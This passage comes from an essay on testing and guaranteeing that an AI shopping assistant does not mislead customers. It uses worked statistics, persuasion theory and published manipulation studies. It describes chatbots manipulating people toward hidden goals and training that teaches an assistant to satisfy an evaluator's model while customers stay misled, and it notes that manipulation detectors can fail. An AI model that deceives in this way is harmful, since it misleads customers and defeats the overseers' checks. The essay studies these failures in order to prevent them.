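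They haven't tested this. They think the most precarious assumption is that the second version would have the same blind spots as the evaluator. A model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the flaw internally. The theorem also requires exact covering, so it doesn't apply to a model that is right about 9,990 messages and wrong about ten. And a non-deception guarantee requires knowing which false beliefs people have, whereas this method is designed to work out what people value.

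### Promising something to every reader in a set

A developer can also make a promise that holds for many models of the reader, instead of choosing one. Suppose a payment repeats monthly, and customers' prior credence that it is a one-off could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. If they think the words "£9 a month" are 20 times as likely when the payment repeats, Bayes' rule gives posteriors between about 0.006 and 0.10. The developer can then promise that no reader in this set will be more than about 10% sure that the payment is a one-off, without knowing anyone's exact prior. If the message only says "£9", and that seems twice as likely for a one-off payment, the posteriors run from 0.18 to 0.82, so the developer can't make that promise.

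Economists have studied similar problems in the theory of persuasion. According to *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023), Kosterina (2022) analysed a sender who knows only that the receiver's prior lies in some set, and who plans for the worst prior in that set. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) treats the receiver's preferences as uncertain within small intervals. In *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026), the sender plans for the worst additional information the receiver might learn.

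Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, derives the set of possible priors from behaviour. The sender observes what a population of people with the receiver's preferences did, without knowing what messages they had seen, and treats as possible every prior that could explain their actions. A developer could do something similar with sales records, though Rosenthal assumes that the sender knows what people want. In all these models, the worst case is the worst for the *sender*, whereas a guarantee of non-deception would have to consider the reader who ends up furthest from the truth.

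Larger sets of human models tend to make answers worse. Suppose "Yes, it's safe on wool" misleads the 4% of customers who will then wash the jumper at 60 degrees. The assistant writes nine sentences to cover them, as well as people who might add bleach and people with wool-blend coats. Everyone who reads all nine understands. But if a fifth of customers give up and guess, and half of those guess wrong, 10% of customers end up with a false belief, and the developer could still report that the assistant caused none of these false beliefs.

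The set therefore has to leave out some readers, and the claim should identify them. A developer might cover every type of reader that makes up at least 1% of customers, and also promise that a certain share of customers will know the answer afterwards, as in the better sample claim.

### Relying less on the model

People can correct some of their own misunderstandings if they can see more of what the agent did. For example, an evaluator with the agent's full record could check whether the log omits a failed installation. The guarantee would then depend on whether people open the record, which is much easier to measure than what they infer without it.

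*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a stronger form of disclosure, which pointed out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's hidden goal without these warnings, and 3.3 points with them. The warnings didn't affect how confident people were in their final beliefs. But the researchers knew the chatbot was manipulative. A developer who relied on such warnings would also have to show that they appear when they should.

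Letting customers ask questions helps less with the subscription, because someone who is sure she will pay only once has no reason to ask whether the payment repeats.

Narrower promises need less knowledge of people, but they also leave more ways to mislead them:

| Promise | What it assumes about people | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant never invents a deadline or a discount | Almost nothing | Misleading with true statements |
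| It shows "£108 in the first year" next to the payment button | They read and understand the figure | Misleading them about anything else |
| The customer must type the first-year total before she can buy | She notices what she is typing | Careless copying |
| At most 2 in 100 more customers are misled than by a plain page | Test participants are like customers | Misleading people about facts not on the list |

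Making the customer type "£108" instead of "£9" warns her about the later payments without any theory of how she interprets prices.

### Testing on real people

Training favours messages that the human model gets wrong, so testers have to draw their test messages from the trained assistant's conversations with customers, not from the data used to build the human model. They have to repeat the test after each round of training.

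If misled readers were easy to recognise, a tester could use simple arithmetic to bound how often the assistant misleads people. Suppose 1% of its messages mislead their readers. The probability that 300 random tests include no misleading message is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. So if she finds none in 300 tests, she can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%.

That result covers only the mix of customers she tested. To say the same about each of ten groups, she needs 300 tests per group, or 3,000 in total. Even then, if the rate is 1% in every group, she has only about a 60% chance of catching the problem in all ten. Raising that to 95% takes about 525 tests per group.

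The groups matter because results from one often don't hold for another. Akbulut and colleagues compared how often an AI changed the beliefs and actions of people in India with how often it did so in the UK or the US, and found a significant difference in 22 of 24 comparisons. Results about investments also didn't predict results about health or politics.

Readers also make mistakes that the assistant didn't cause. If 5% of people misstate the price after reading a plain page, 300 tests will produce about 15 wrong answers even if the assistant is perfectly clear. To have an 80% chance of telling a 6% error rate from a 5% one, the tester needs about 6,400 readers of the plain page and another 6,400 readers of the assistant's answers.

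Showing each message to several people is more efficient. Suppose 1% of messages each mislead 60% of their readers, and the tester shows each of 300 messages to ten people. If she flags every message that at least four people misread, she will flag about 19 in 20 of the misleading messages in her sample and about one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. However, the extra readers see someone else's conversation, which may be easier to judge than their own.

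Simulated customers can add a little precision if the tester corrects them with real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review methods for doing this. In the simplest case,

corrected rate = simulated rate in the large sample + (real rate − simulated rate in the small sample)

Suppose a simulation of 10,000 customers predicts that 4% will misread the price. The tester also questions 1,000 of these customers, chosen at random, and finds that 12% misread it, while the simulation had predicted 5% for the same 1,000. The corrected rate is 4 + (12 − 5) = 11%. Even if the simulation is badly biased, the corrected rate is right on average, provided that the simulation wasn't trained on the answers of the people in the test.

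The gains so far are small. In a study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Skipping the correction is risky even when the simulation is accurate. In another study they cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet 95% confidence intervals based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

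Testers who mislead participants also owe them a correction, like the one participants received in the conspiracy-theory study. A tester of the shopping assistant can stop people at the payment page, ask what they think they will pay, and tell them the real price before they spend anything.

### Signs that the guarantee has failed

The clearest warning comes from comparing the human model's predictions with what people believe after each round of training. Suppose the tester questions 1,000 customers each time:

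| Round of training | Customers the model predicts will misread the price | Customers who do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 9% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% |
| 3 | 2% | 9% |

Training has taught the assistant to satisfy the model without making its messages any clearer to customers. Someone who saw only the middle column would wrongly think the assistant had become four times as honest.

Other signs are less conclusive but worth investigating:

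- Sales jump after retraining although the product and price haven't changed.
- One group of customers does much worse than the average, or the assistant has started writing to them differently.
- Participants in tests understand the price, but more real customers ask for refunds, which suggests that the participants aren't typical.
- Automatic detectors find fewer manipulative messages, but people's beliefs shift as much as before. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, and their scores didn't track how far participants' beliefs had moved.

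### What developers have published

Some developers already do parts of this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could contribute to severe harm, including one for harmful manipulation that the company calls exploratory. Lower "alert thresholds" give early warning. The company allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it takes precautions as though the model had. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and stayed below the alert thresholds.

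Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind this result, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes such testing as ongoing. Checking a non-deception guarantee also requires real participants and a comparison group, but researchers would have to ask them about facts. These participants gave opinions and preferences, so the results don't show how many people came to believe something false. The supplements and investment funds were also fictitious, partly because harming participants would be unethical.

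The company repeats its assessment for a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. That rule makes sense for a limit on what a model *can* do, but a guarantee against deception needs a stricter one, because retraining an assistant to sell more subscriptions could change which messages it sends without making it more capable.
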